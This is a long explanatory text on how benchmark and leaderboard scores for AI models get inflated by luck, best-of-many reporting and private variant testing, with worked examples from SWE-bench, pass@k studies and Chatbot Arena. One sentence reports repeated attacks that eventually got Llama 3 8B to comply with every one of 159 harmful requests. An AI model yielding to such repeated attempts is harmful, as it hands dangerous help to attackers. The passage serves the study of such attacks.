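The method treats the full benchmark as the endless pool of possible tasks and each draw as a benchmark sampled from it. Each draw uses the same tasks for every model, which preserves the correlations between their scores.

The usual version of this technique, the bootstrap, draws as many tasks as the original sample had, which works poorly when several models are nearly tied. Some of the gap between their published scores is luck, but the bootstrap treats the whole gap as real. The entry that was lucky the first time therefore wins too many of the draws, and its estimated excess is too small. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise to each draw, so these accidental gaps matter less.

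Drawing too few tasks also hides real differences. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model nearly always wins, and its score is inflated by less than 0.01 points on average. Their method still subtracts 0.18 points, and would subtract 0.82 if it drew only 41 tasks at a time. When the true scores are 50% and 50.5%, the weaker model wins 43% of the time, and the correction reduces the average inflation of the winner's score from 1.23 points to 0.22.

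For a benchmark with N tasks, the method draws N^0.9 of them by default, or 268 on SWE-bench Verified. No theory gives the best exponent for a particular leaderboard. Drawing only 12 tasks on SWE-bench Verified would raise the correction for first place from 1.12 points to 1.91. In simulations where the true scores were known, the default was within 8% of the most accurate choice, except when all the models were equally good.

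### Rank probabilities and tiers

The same draws also show how uncertain the order is. An entry's probability of holding a given rank is the share of draws in which it finishes there. Two entries share the lead on SWE-bench Verified, each with 396 tasks solved (79.2%). One came first in 30.5% of the draws and the other in 29.0%. The third-place entry, which solved two fewer tasks, came first in 26.4%.

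These figures show how often each entry ranks first when the tasks are redrawn, not the probability that it is truly the best. Because each draw has only 268 tasks, the order changes more than it would with 500.

Xu and colleagues then report each entry's 80% rank interval, which leaves out roughly the best 10% and worst 10% of the entry's finishes. The interval runs from 1st to 6th for both leaders, and from 5th to 21st for the two entries that tied for ninth.

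The intervals also divide the leaderboard into tiers. Going down the ranking, the method adds each entry to the current tier as long as all the tier's intervals share at least one rank, and otherwise starts a new tier. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier has 13 entries, whose intervals all include sixth place.

The top tier's size of 13 depends heavily on the settings. With 95% intervals it has 24 entries, and with 99% intervals it has 29. The tasks also come from only 12 software projects, and a model that does well on one task from a project may do well on the others. When Xu and colleagues grouped the tasks by project to account for this, the top tier shrank to four. The correction for first place changed much less, from 1.12 points to 1.16. We can therefore trust the size of the inflation on this benchmark more than the boundary of the top tier.

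### How large the corrections are

The method lowers the two leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 0.90 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The correction is smaller than 1.12 points because the two entries are tied, so each gets the average of the corrections for first and second place.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a convincing record should lead by more than the estimated inflation, which was 0.90 points for the field of February 2026. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that those seven records were luck. The field had different leaders when they were set. Each earlier record was probably inflated too, so part of the inflation cancels when we compare an old record with a new one. McNemar's test, which uses the tasks on which the two entries disagree, gives more direct evidence about any particular rise.

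Across all 14 benchmarks in the study, the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. The top tier had more than one entry on 12 of the 14. The table shows a selection. Tau2-Bench simulates customer service, and WildBench uses a judge model to grade replies to requests from real users.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction, in points | Entries in top tier |
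|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

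The largest corrections are on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, but the leader's margin also matters. The retail and telecom tests have the same number of tasks and entries, yet the telecom leader was well ahead and came first in 94% of the draws. Its lead is less secure than that suggests, because the telecom tasks fall into three types of problem, and treating each type as a group raises the correction from 0.18 points to 1.05.

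On WildBench the correction is less than a tenth of a point, but the top two entries still share a tier.

### Checking the correction on simulated leaderboards

Xu and colleagues also tested the method on the 100 simulated leaderboards mentioned earlier, each with 173 models and 472 tasks. The table compares the winner's score, before and after several corrections, with the winner's known true score. The average error shows whether a method is biased, and the typical error (the root mean square) also includes errors that cancel out when averaged over many leaderboards.

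| Correction | Average error, in points | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Redrawing fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Redrawing the full number of tasks | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage with a beta distribution | 1.10 | 1.75 |

Redrawing fewer tasks removed about 85% of the bias, but the winner's corrected score was still typically off by about 1.5 points. The method corrects for winners' average luck but doesn't measure how lucky a particular winner was.

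Shrinkage did much worse, removing only 22% of the bias, probably because one smooth curve was fitted to the whole field, from very weak entries to the crowd of strong ones at the top. When scores are so widely spread, noise is a tiny part of their variance. With an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, the formula would take only about a quarter of a point off a leader at 79%. But luck matters far more among the few closely matched entries competing for first place.

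This doesn't contradict Dawid's argument, which requires the right skill distribution. Xu and colleagues tested only one distribution, a beta fitted as if the models' errors were independent. One that captured the clustering of models near the top could do better.

### What the method can't correct

Xu and colleagues warn that the method can leave some bias or correct too much when the gaps between models are about as large as the noise. They also note that it uses recorded answers and grades, so it doesn't measure how results would change if the models answered again or a judge regraded them. Redrawing the tasks does account for luck that affects each task separately, because that luck is already present in the recorded results. The method would not correct for a server failure that spoils half a run or a judge that favors one developer's models.

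Training on the benchmark's questions raises a model's score on every draw, so the method can't detect that either. Developers can also adjust a model repeatedly in response to its scores on the same tasks.

Another stated limit is selective reporting, because the calculation includes the 173 entries on the leaderboard but no results that developers withheld. If a developer ran a model ten times and submitted only the best run, that entry's score on all 500 tasks would include the extra luck. The method uses that score in place of the true one, so it would not remove the extra luck.

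## When a developer publishes the best of many attempts

How much a developer gains by publishing the best of many tries depends mainly on whether it picked the best attempt at each task or the best run of the whole benchmark.

### Retrying each task or rerunning the benchmark

The ten runs of DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, which Bjarnason and colleagues made on SWE-bench Verified, allow a direct comparison:

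| What counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Average run (pass@1) | 34.4% |
| Best whole run of ten | 37.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) | 52.9% |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts (pass^5) | 15.5% |

Picking the best of ten runs adds 2.6 points. Five attempts at each task add 18.5, although they take only half as much computing.

The best full run includes lucky successes on some tasks and unlucky failures on others, and these mostly cancel. Retrying each task and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds keeps every lucky success and drops the failures that would offset it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 500 tasks. The best of five runs would score 52.6% on average, but pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, would be 96.9%. With 50,000 tasks, the best run would score only 50.3%, because luck averages out over more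 tasks, and pass@5 would still be 96.9%.

To estimate these figures from m attempts at each task, of which c succeeded, Bjarnason and colleagues average the following over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The first formula gives the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the m include at least one success. If a model solved a task in two of ten attempts, its pass@5 on that task is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, and its pass^5 is zero. Putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^5 underestimates pass@5 on average. In this example, the observed rate of 0.2 gives 67%.

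The formula works only if k is no larger than m, and Hariri and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes very noisy as k approaches m. When the two are equal, a single success earns the same score as success on every attempt. If both are ten, a task that the model has a 7% chance of solving on each attempt would count as solved about half the time.

### The same integral as the pilots' survival

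If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, average this over tasks of different difficulty:

pass@k = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k P(p) dp

Here P(p) describes how common each success chance is among the tasks. The integral is the same one that gave the share of pilots who survived n fights, with tasks in place of pilots and the model's first success on a task in place of a pilot's defeat. Pass@k is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts.

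Similarly, pass^k = ∫ p^k P(p) dp. pass^k depends mostly on the tasks the model solves almost every time, while pass@k at large k depends on the tasks it almost never solves.

DeepSWE-preview's scores show that its chance of success varies greatly between tasks. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve 87.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 0.5% in all five (pass^5). If it always solved 34.4% of the tasks and never solved the others, both scores would be 34.4%. The measured scores, 52.9% and 15.5%, lie between these extremes. A beta distribution of success chances with parameters 0.21 and 0.40, which matches pass@1 and pass@5, predicts a pass^5 of 17.7%, fairly close to the measured 15.5%.

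On this beta curve, the model solves 34% of tasks on the first attempt, 13% of the remaining tasks on the second and about 5% of those still left on the fifth. The pilots' defeat rate fell similarly, but learning can't explain the model's decline, because it starts each attempt from scratch. The decline must come from the easier tasks dropping out.

### Why rare successes decide the score at large k

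In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues let language models attempt each of a set of mathematics and programming problems 10,000 times. They measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Its negative logarithm, which is nearly the same as the failure rate when failures are rare, often fell as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this is puzzling, because the failure rate on any single problem is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and this falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. They confirmed that the failure rate fell exponentially on the individual problems.

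This happens because a model's chance of success varies from problem to problem. After 1,000 attempts, a model has almost certainly solved a problem on which it has a 1% chance per attempt, but it has a 90% chance of still not having solved one on which it has a 1 in 10,000 chance. After k attempts, the remaining failures come almost entirely from problems with a success chance of about 1/k or less per attempt.

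Suppose that P(p) is close to c × p^(α−1) for small p, where c and α are constants. If we substitute z = pk in the integral, (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z) as k grows, and what remains is

1 − pass@k ≈ c × Γ(α) × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for any given α. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this shape near zero.

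They also explained why Llama 3 8B was an exception. When researchers repeatedly tried to get models to comply with 159 harmful requests, the attacks' average failure rate on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. The attacks eventually succeeded on every request, so there was no group of nearly hopeless requests to slow the decline.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted beta distributions to curves from Brown's data and found a typical exponent of about 0.35. With that exponent, halving the number of unsolved problems takes about seven times as many attempts. Levi noted that one can also infer the spread of difficulty from the pass@k curve, much as Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred the pilots' skills from their records.

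But a good fit doesn't prove this explanation is right. Levi fitted the curves about as well at large k with a different model, in which every problem is equally hard but later attempts increasingly resemble earlier ones. To tell the two apart, we need the results for each problem as well as the average curve.

### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

Thousands of attempts per task are expensive, so researchers try to forecast pass@k from a few. The most common method fits a straight line to the early results on a logarithmic plot. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several errors in this method. It treats the estimates for different k as independent, although they all come from the same attempts, and it doesn't account for some estimates being noisier than others. It also assumes that the power law already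 holds at small k. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem, and used most of the attempts on the problems the model had solved least often. In tests on three datasets, their forecasts were the closest to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem.

They also derived how an ideal experimenter would divide the attempts among problems. Each problem's share should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the model's chance of solving it in one attempt and k is the number of attempts in pass@k. This share is highest at p = 1/(2k), so the most informative problems for a forecast of pass@1000 are those the model solves once in 2,000 attempts on average. Whether it solves an easy problem 25% or 75% of the time hardly affects the forecast.

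Every method has to make an assumption about the hardest problems. As with the pilots, n attempts per task determine only the first n moments of P(p). *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that this leaves pass@k uncertain for k above n, even with an unlimited number of tasks, except in special cases.

Researchers calculated how the number of attempts affects uncertainty about Llama-3-70B's failure rate on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate after 1,000 attempts was about 3.1%. With only 16 attempts per problem, the results would be compatible with any rate from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range would shrink to between 3.1% and 3.2%.

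A single hard problem can make a forecast of the failure rate after many attempts badly wrong. On 127 grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B solved one problem 13 times in 10,000 attempts and each of the others more than 20% of the time. After 1,000 attempts, the expected share of problems still unsolved is about 0.2%, and that one problem accounts for practically all of it. The best-fitting beta distribution barely reflected that problem and predicted 0.001%.

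On 87 of 140 programming contest problems, the model failed in all 10,000 attempts. Singh and Singh estimate its overall failure rate after 1,000 attempts at 71% if its chance of solving those 87 problems is exactly zero, and at 68% if they allow for small chances that the data can't rule out. They recommend that researchers who forecast with a beta distribution report those forecasts separately from direct measurements and give the full range of results that the data allow.

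The beta curve for DeepSWE-preview would put its pass@1000 at about 85%. If we knew only that its pass@5 was 52.9%, its true pass@1000 could be almost anything from 52.9% to 100%.

### When pass@k is a fair measure

Pass@k is a useful measure when the user can recognize a correct answer, has the resources for k attempts and isn't harmed by the wrong ones. Writing a program that must pass a thorough set of tests and searching for a proof that a computer can check both meet these conditions. Without a good check, the user can't achieve the higher score. A programmer who had five fixes from DeepSWE-preview for each problem and chose among them at random would get only 34.4% of them right. If an agent's mistakes take effect immediately, as when it sends payments, pass^k is more relevant.

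Guessing can also raise pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Qwen model on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. The model reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts, but random guessing among 30 equally likely answers would reach 97% after 100.

Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If G(τ) is this share, then

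pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@τ, and the weight shifts toward values of τ near zero as k grows. At k = 100, half the weight falls on τ below 0.7%, so pass@100 depends heavily on whether the model ever succeeds and very little on whether it succeeds reliably.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. On a harder set of probability questions, the original Qwen model had a higher pass@k at large k than versions trained further by trial and error. But across five types of mathematics task, the original solved 1.1% of the tasks at least 80% of the time, while the best of the further-trained versions solved 23.3% that reliably. The extra training made the model much more reliable, which pass@k at large k doesn't show.

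Comparing one model's pass@k with another's pass@1 is misleading. In the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 of 52.9% is 18 points higher than Devstral-2's pass@1 of 34.9%. With one attempt each, the two models are only half a point apart. With five attempts, Devstral-2 reached about 60% at temperature zero, so comparing pass@5 scores would put Devstral-2 ahead.

Even at equal k, the order can depend on which k we choose. *BenchBench-Cloning* tests whether AI systems can plan molecular cloning, the laboratory work of assembling pieces of DNA. Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Cloning*, gave each system ten attempts at 50 tasks and checked the resulting protocols in a simulator:

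| System | One attempt | At least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.0% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.4% | 66% |

Claude succeeded on 95 attempts across 29 tasks, and Sol succeeded on 82 across 33. Claude was the better choice for someone who would try once, and Sol for someone who could try ten times and test every protocol. The reversal may be partly luck, because the gaps are small (2.6 percentage points in success rate and four tasks solved) and a pass@10 estimate is noisiest when it comes from exactly ten attempts.

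Comparing models on equal numbers of attempts may also be unfair if one model costs much more than another. In the same study, the average cost per attempt differed more than tenfold between systems with comparable scores. If a user can check the answers, ten attempts by a cheap model may be a reasonable alternative to one attempt by an expensive model, and the fair comparison is at equal cost.

The best use of a budget also depends on how many tasks are waiting. Meir and colleagues proved that, to solve as many tasks as possible with a fixed number of attempts, a model should move on after each failure and return to a task only when it has tried all the others. DeepSWE-preview would solve 1.7 tasks on average if it tried five new tasks once each, but it would have only a 53% chance of solving a single task if it used all five attempts on it. As long as there are new tasks to try, pass@1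 determines how many the model solves.

### The likelihood of a reported maximum

A published score is harder to interpret when a developer runs the whole benchmark many times and reports only the highest result as if it came from a single run.

Let f(x) be the probability density of a single run's score and F(x) the chance that a run scores x or less. The highest of N independent runs is at most x only if all N are, which has probability F(x)^N. Differentiating gives the density of the highest score:

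N f(x) F(x)^(N−1)

The ordinary likelihood uses only f(x) and leaves out F(x)^(N−1), the chance that the other runs all scored lower. This factor depends on the true score. If the model were as good as its best run, about half of the other runs should have beaten that score, and it would be unlikely that none did. Leaving the factor out therefore makes the estimate of the true score too high.

Suppose we knew only that DeepSWE-preview scored 37.0% and that its scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. For each number of runs, the table shows the true score on these 500 tasks that would make the published result most likely.

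| Number of runs, N | Most likely true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% |
| 5 | 35.4% |
| 10 | 34.9% |
| 27 | 34.2% |
| 100 | 33.4% |

The calculation with the correct N comes within half a point of the actual average of all ten runs, 34.4%. The correction also grows slowly with N, and would be less than four points even for 100 runs, because this agent's score varies little from one full run to the next.

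When a research team keeps a record of everything it tried, it can measure the effect of its own search. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a test for methods of spotting important research topics early. The team kept the predictions of all its methods fixed, shuffled the correct answers among the topics 20,000 times and recorded the best method's score each time. By luck alone, the best method never got more than 47 hits in 120 places. In an earlier version of the test, the combination of methods that the team chose after seeing the scores got 88 hits, and the one it chose without seeing them got 82. The team reports the lower figure in such cases.

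### One pilot or the best of 27

Without such a record, outsiders can't work out how good the model is from the maximum alone. The pilots show why. Suppose a squadron announces that one of its pilots has won 40 fights in a row and says nothing about the others. At the average German defeat rate of 0.107 per recorded fight, a pilot who keeps fighting until defeated reaches 40 victories with probability

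(1 − 0.107)^40 ≈ 1.1%

This seems to show that the pilot is exceptional. But if the squadron has 27 such pilots, the chance that at least one of them reaches 40 is

1 − (1 − 0.011)^27 ≈ 25%

A single pilot would have the same 25% chance with a defeat rate of 0.034, less than a third of the average. The announcement is equally probable whether it comes from one excellent pilot or from 27 average ones. Other combinations of skill and numbers fit just as well:

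| Pilots in the squadron | Defeat rate that gives a 25% chance of a 40-victory record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 8.5% |
| 27 | 10.7% |
| 100 | 13.6% |

With 100 pilots, they could all be worse than average.

We can't infer the squadron's size from the best pilot's exact record. If the best pilot won exactly 40 fights before losing, the likelihood is about 3.5 times as high for a squadron of 27 as for a single pilot, using the best-fitting defeat rate for each. But the factor would be the same for a record of 20 or 80 victories, so more data of the same kind, such as a longer winning streak, would not help.

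The other pilots' records would solve this problem. In a squadron of 27 average pilots, the other 26 would typically have won about eight fights each, and the ordinary likelihood of all 27 records would give a good estimate of their skill. Simkin and Roychowdhury could estimate the German pilots' skill because they had the records of the whole force. The records of just the 12 pilots with 40 or more victories would have made the force look far better than it was.

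The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that publishes one high score. Publishing the highest score doesn't mislead readers if the developer also reports the number of runs and their average. Without either figure, an outsider can calculate only which combinations of skill and number of runs would explain the score.

### Records that anyone can check

Some records don't need correction for the number of attempts. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12, but in 11 dimensions nobody knows the exact value. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents on a public platform, EinsteinArena, raised the best known arrangement in 11 dimensions from 593 spheres to 604.

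Anyone can confirm this record by checking all 182,106 pairs of spheres for overlaps. The arrangement is valid however many attempts the agents needed to find it. The 604 spheres are the result itself, whereas a benchmark score is a noisy estimate, so this record needs no correction for noise or the winner's curse.

But the record reveals little about how often the agents succeed. EinsteinArena stores a submission only if it improves on the agent's previous best, and agents can test any number of candidates on their own computers before submitting one. By May 2026, agents had improved the best known results on 11 of the platform's 15 listed problems. Nobody knows how many agents tried or how many attempts they made, so 73% isn't a useful success rate. It is also hard to credit a single solver. The first improvement, to 594 spheres, started from one agent's arrangement, which another agent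 refined with a different method.

A checked record can still be wrong if the checker makes mistakes. If a checker accepted one in 1,000 wrong answers, a solver that made 1,000 wrong attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. On the kissing problem, an agent had reduced the remaining overlaps to less than 10^(−50), but the arrangement became valid only when the agent replaced its nearly whole numbers with exact whole numbers. The platform's operators add checks for invalid submissions and correct the checking programs when agents expose errors in them.

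Many useful products fall between a mathematical construction and a benchmark score, because we can measure their quality closely but not exactly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents repeated the same job several times. The experimenters measured quality by AUC, which shows how well a program separates two classes of cases. They chose the best result on one set of data and measured it on another. The variation in quality between runs was about 20 times the measurement noise, and the two sets of data ranked the runs almost identically, so choosing the best result on the first set was almost as good as choosing it on the second.

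The best of several attempts was therefore really better in this case, and a few attempts were enough for someone who needed one good program. To find out which of two similar agents is better at producing such programs, the experimenters would need many runs of each, including the poor ones.

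## When a developer publishes the best of many variants

Unlike reruns of one model, variants differ in true score, so a developer that releases the highest scorer of 27 is selecting partly for skill and partly for luck. The share of the winner's lead that is real depends on how much the variants differ in skill relative to the noise in their scores.

### Real gain and inflation

Suppose the variants' true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of τ, and each measured score adds independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. On average, the highest of N measured scores exceeds the average variant's by

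total lead = e_N × √(τ² + σ²)

where e_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve, as tabulated earlier (2.00 for 27 variants).

By the shrinkage formula, a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real on average, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the total lead by each share gives

real gain = e_N τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

inflation = e_N σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

The real gain is the amount by which the chosen variant's true score exceeds that of a typical variant. The inflation is the amount by which its measured score exceeds its own true score. For 27 variants, in rating points:

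| True spread τ | Noise σ | Total lead | Real gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 44.7 | 35.8 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 20.9 | 19.2 | 1.7 |

When τ and σ are both 10, about 14 points of the lead are real and 14 are luck. If more measurement cuts the noise, σ, to 3, about 19 are real and 2 are luck. The published score drops by seven points, but the released model is five points better because the developer is less likely to pick the wrong variant by luck.

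The ratio of inflation to real gain is σ²/τ², the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the variants' true scores, and it doesn't depend on the number of variants. Someone who knows only that a company tested 27 variants therefore can't tell how much of the winner's lead was luck. The company can work it out from the 27 scores. If their standard deviation is 14.1 points and that of the noise is 10, subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of 10 for the true scores, so the best estimate is that half of the winner's lead over the other variants was luck.

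### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors write the prompts and vote between two anonymous answers, and Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models can be compared even if they never met, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. Arena converts the strengths to a more familiar scale:

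score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

On this scale, a model should win 51.4% of its votes against a model rated 10 points lower, and 64% against one rated 100 points lower.

The noise in a variant's score depends mainly on how many votes it receives. Singh and colleagues calculate that n votes against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000. Noise of 10 points, as in the table above, corresponds to about 1,200 votes per variant, and noise of 3 points to about 13,400.

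This formula is approximate. Ties can make a score vary less than the formula predicts, because a tie counted as half a win is less extreme than a win or a loss. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since July 2025 the calculation has given rarer battles more weight, which widens the confidence intervals.

Votes are also limited, so a developer that tests more variants may get fewer votes on each. Suppose it can collect 30,000 votes in total and its variants have a true spread of 10 points:

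| Variants | Votes on each | Real gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| 27 | 1,111 | 13.9 | 15.0 |
| 50 | 600 | 13.0 | 26.1 |

Testing 50 variants instead of 10 inflates the released model's score by another 21 points without making the model any better. Beyond a certain number, extra variants raise the score only through luck, unless the total number of votes also increases.

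### Counting the private variants

Arena didn't announce which companies were testing unreleased models, so Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images, for a total of 43.

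These counts depend on the models' answers about who made them. A model codenamed "kronus" identified itself as Meta's in 73 answers, but others in the count of 27 did so in only one or two. Such answers may also be wrong, especially if one company built its model on another's. The researchers also couldn't identify 14 models, so the true numbers could be higher or lower. Arena published a detailed list of objections to the paper but didn't dispute the 27.

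Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how those variants scored. To find out how much such testing can help, Singh and colleagues ran an experiment with models from Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

In March 2025, for the paper "The Leaderboard Illusion", researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, so the gap had a standard error of about 15 points. Identical copies would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

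Arena objected that this was ordinary statistical noise and not evidence that the copies would rank differently in the long run. That is true, but because of that noise, choosing between the copies inflates the score. A developer that always published the higher-scoring of two such copies would gain about six points on average without improving the model.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been among the final candidates in Cohere's own tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. With noise of about 12 points in each score, luck alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other. The best estimate of the true gap depends on how much such variants typically differ. It is 15 points if their true scores have a spread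 of 10, and 28 points if they have a spread of 20. The evidence is weaker if the researchers chose this pair because its scores were far apart, and they describe the scores as the extreme ends of what they saw.

### The argument over the simulations

Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer with up to 50 variants whose true scores averaged 1200. Their original figure showed a gain of 100 points from 20 variants, according to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena team. In the revised paper, the main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but a summary still gives about 100 points from ten.

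Arena replied that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve, and that its result came entirely from a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The formula for the total lead supports this objection, because a suitable spread can produce any gain. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points among the measured scores, and a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires 65. The revised simulation is more realistic because it generates individual votes and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, but it still requires an assumption about how much the variants differ.

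The Arena team's more important objection was that the simulation mixed true differences between variants with noise in their scores. Finding the best model, it argued, is what a benchmark is for. The formulas for real gain and inflation support this point too. In one of their examples, Singh and colleagues assume 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, and call the whole resulting gain of about 56 points "bias". With the exact expected maximum, the gain is about 47 points, of which 43 are real and only 4 are inflation. (Their figure is higher because they use √(2 ln N) in place of e_N, which gives 2.80 for 50 variants when the exact value is 2.25.)

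The two sides' estimates of the inflation from luck alone are close. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate inflation of 17.7 points; using the exact expected maximum lowers this to 14.3. The Arena team's own simulation, based on real votes, gave about 11 points. The difference may come from ties. Most of the public disagreement was therefore about whether the benefit of choosing a better variant should count as bias.

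However, Arena went too far when it concluded that any non-trivial rise must come from substantial improvements to the model. Luck can also raise the top score, by an amount that depends on the number of votes. If 27 identical variants each received 1,000 votes, the highest score among them would be about 22 points too high on average. That is more than the gap between the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which had four models ranked between them.

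Error bars don't account for this kind of luck, because each confidence interval reflects the noise in one model's score and not how the developer chose that model. The "rank spread" that Arena now shows beside each model's rank has the same limitation, since it gives the best and worst positions those intervals allow. If a developer picks the best of 27 identical variants, the chosen variant's true score falls below its 95% interval about half the time. If the variants' true scores vary as much as the noise, this happens about a quarter of the time.

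### How quickly fresh votes remove the inflation

Once a model is public, new visitors vote on it. These votes played no part in the developer's choice of variant, so luck in them is as likely to lower the model's score as to raise it. Arena argued that the selection bias therefore soon goes to zero.

How quickly the inflation fades depends on how many votes came in before the release. If the score gives old and new votes equal weight, the fraction of the inflation that remains equals the old votes' share of the total. The best of 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each starts out about 13 points too high. It is still about 8 points too high after 2,000 new votes, and about one point too high after 27,000.

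Discarding the early votes would remove the inflation immediately, but the score would be noisier at first. Arena can do this. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward, according to its changelog, where it gave no reason for the change.

If a variant really was better than the others at pleasing Arena's voters, it will keep that advantage in fresh votes.

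### Unequal testing

A real gain can still make a comparison between developers unfair. Suppose company B's variants are 10 points better than company A's on average. B submits one variant without testing any on Arena, while A tests 27 and publishes the best. With τ and σ both at 10 points, A's published score should be about 18 points higher than B's. Fresh votes would reduce A's lead to about 4 points. If B had also published the best of 27 variants, it would have led by 10 points.

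Singh and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a simulation. A's released model is the better one, so the ranking works for someone who only wants to choose a model. But it misleads anyone who uses it to judge which company is better at building models, because part of A's advantage comes from testing more variants on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about whether every company had the same chance to do this. They found no private models from academic labs and report that Cohere had never submitted any before their experiments. They concluded that only some developers knew they could test several variants. Arena answered that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that larger companies tested more models because they developed more. It had helped Cohere test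 nine models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

Both accounts can be true. The nine models show that Arena didn't reserve private testing for the largest companies. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would state that all providers could test multiple variants, and developers who had read the earlier rules may well not have known this. LMArena, as the site was then called, added that statement by May 2025. Small developers now have the same formal right as large ones, but they still have fewer variants to submit.

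### Llama 4 and the voters' taste

A model's true score on Arena measures how often visitors prefer its answers. A developer can raise it by making the model more accurate or by changing its tone, length or formatting. The formulas treat both as real gains because neither would disappear with more votes. If 27 variants differ mainly in style, the best one will be mainly the one whose style visitors like most.

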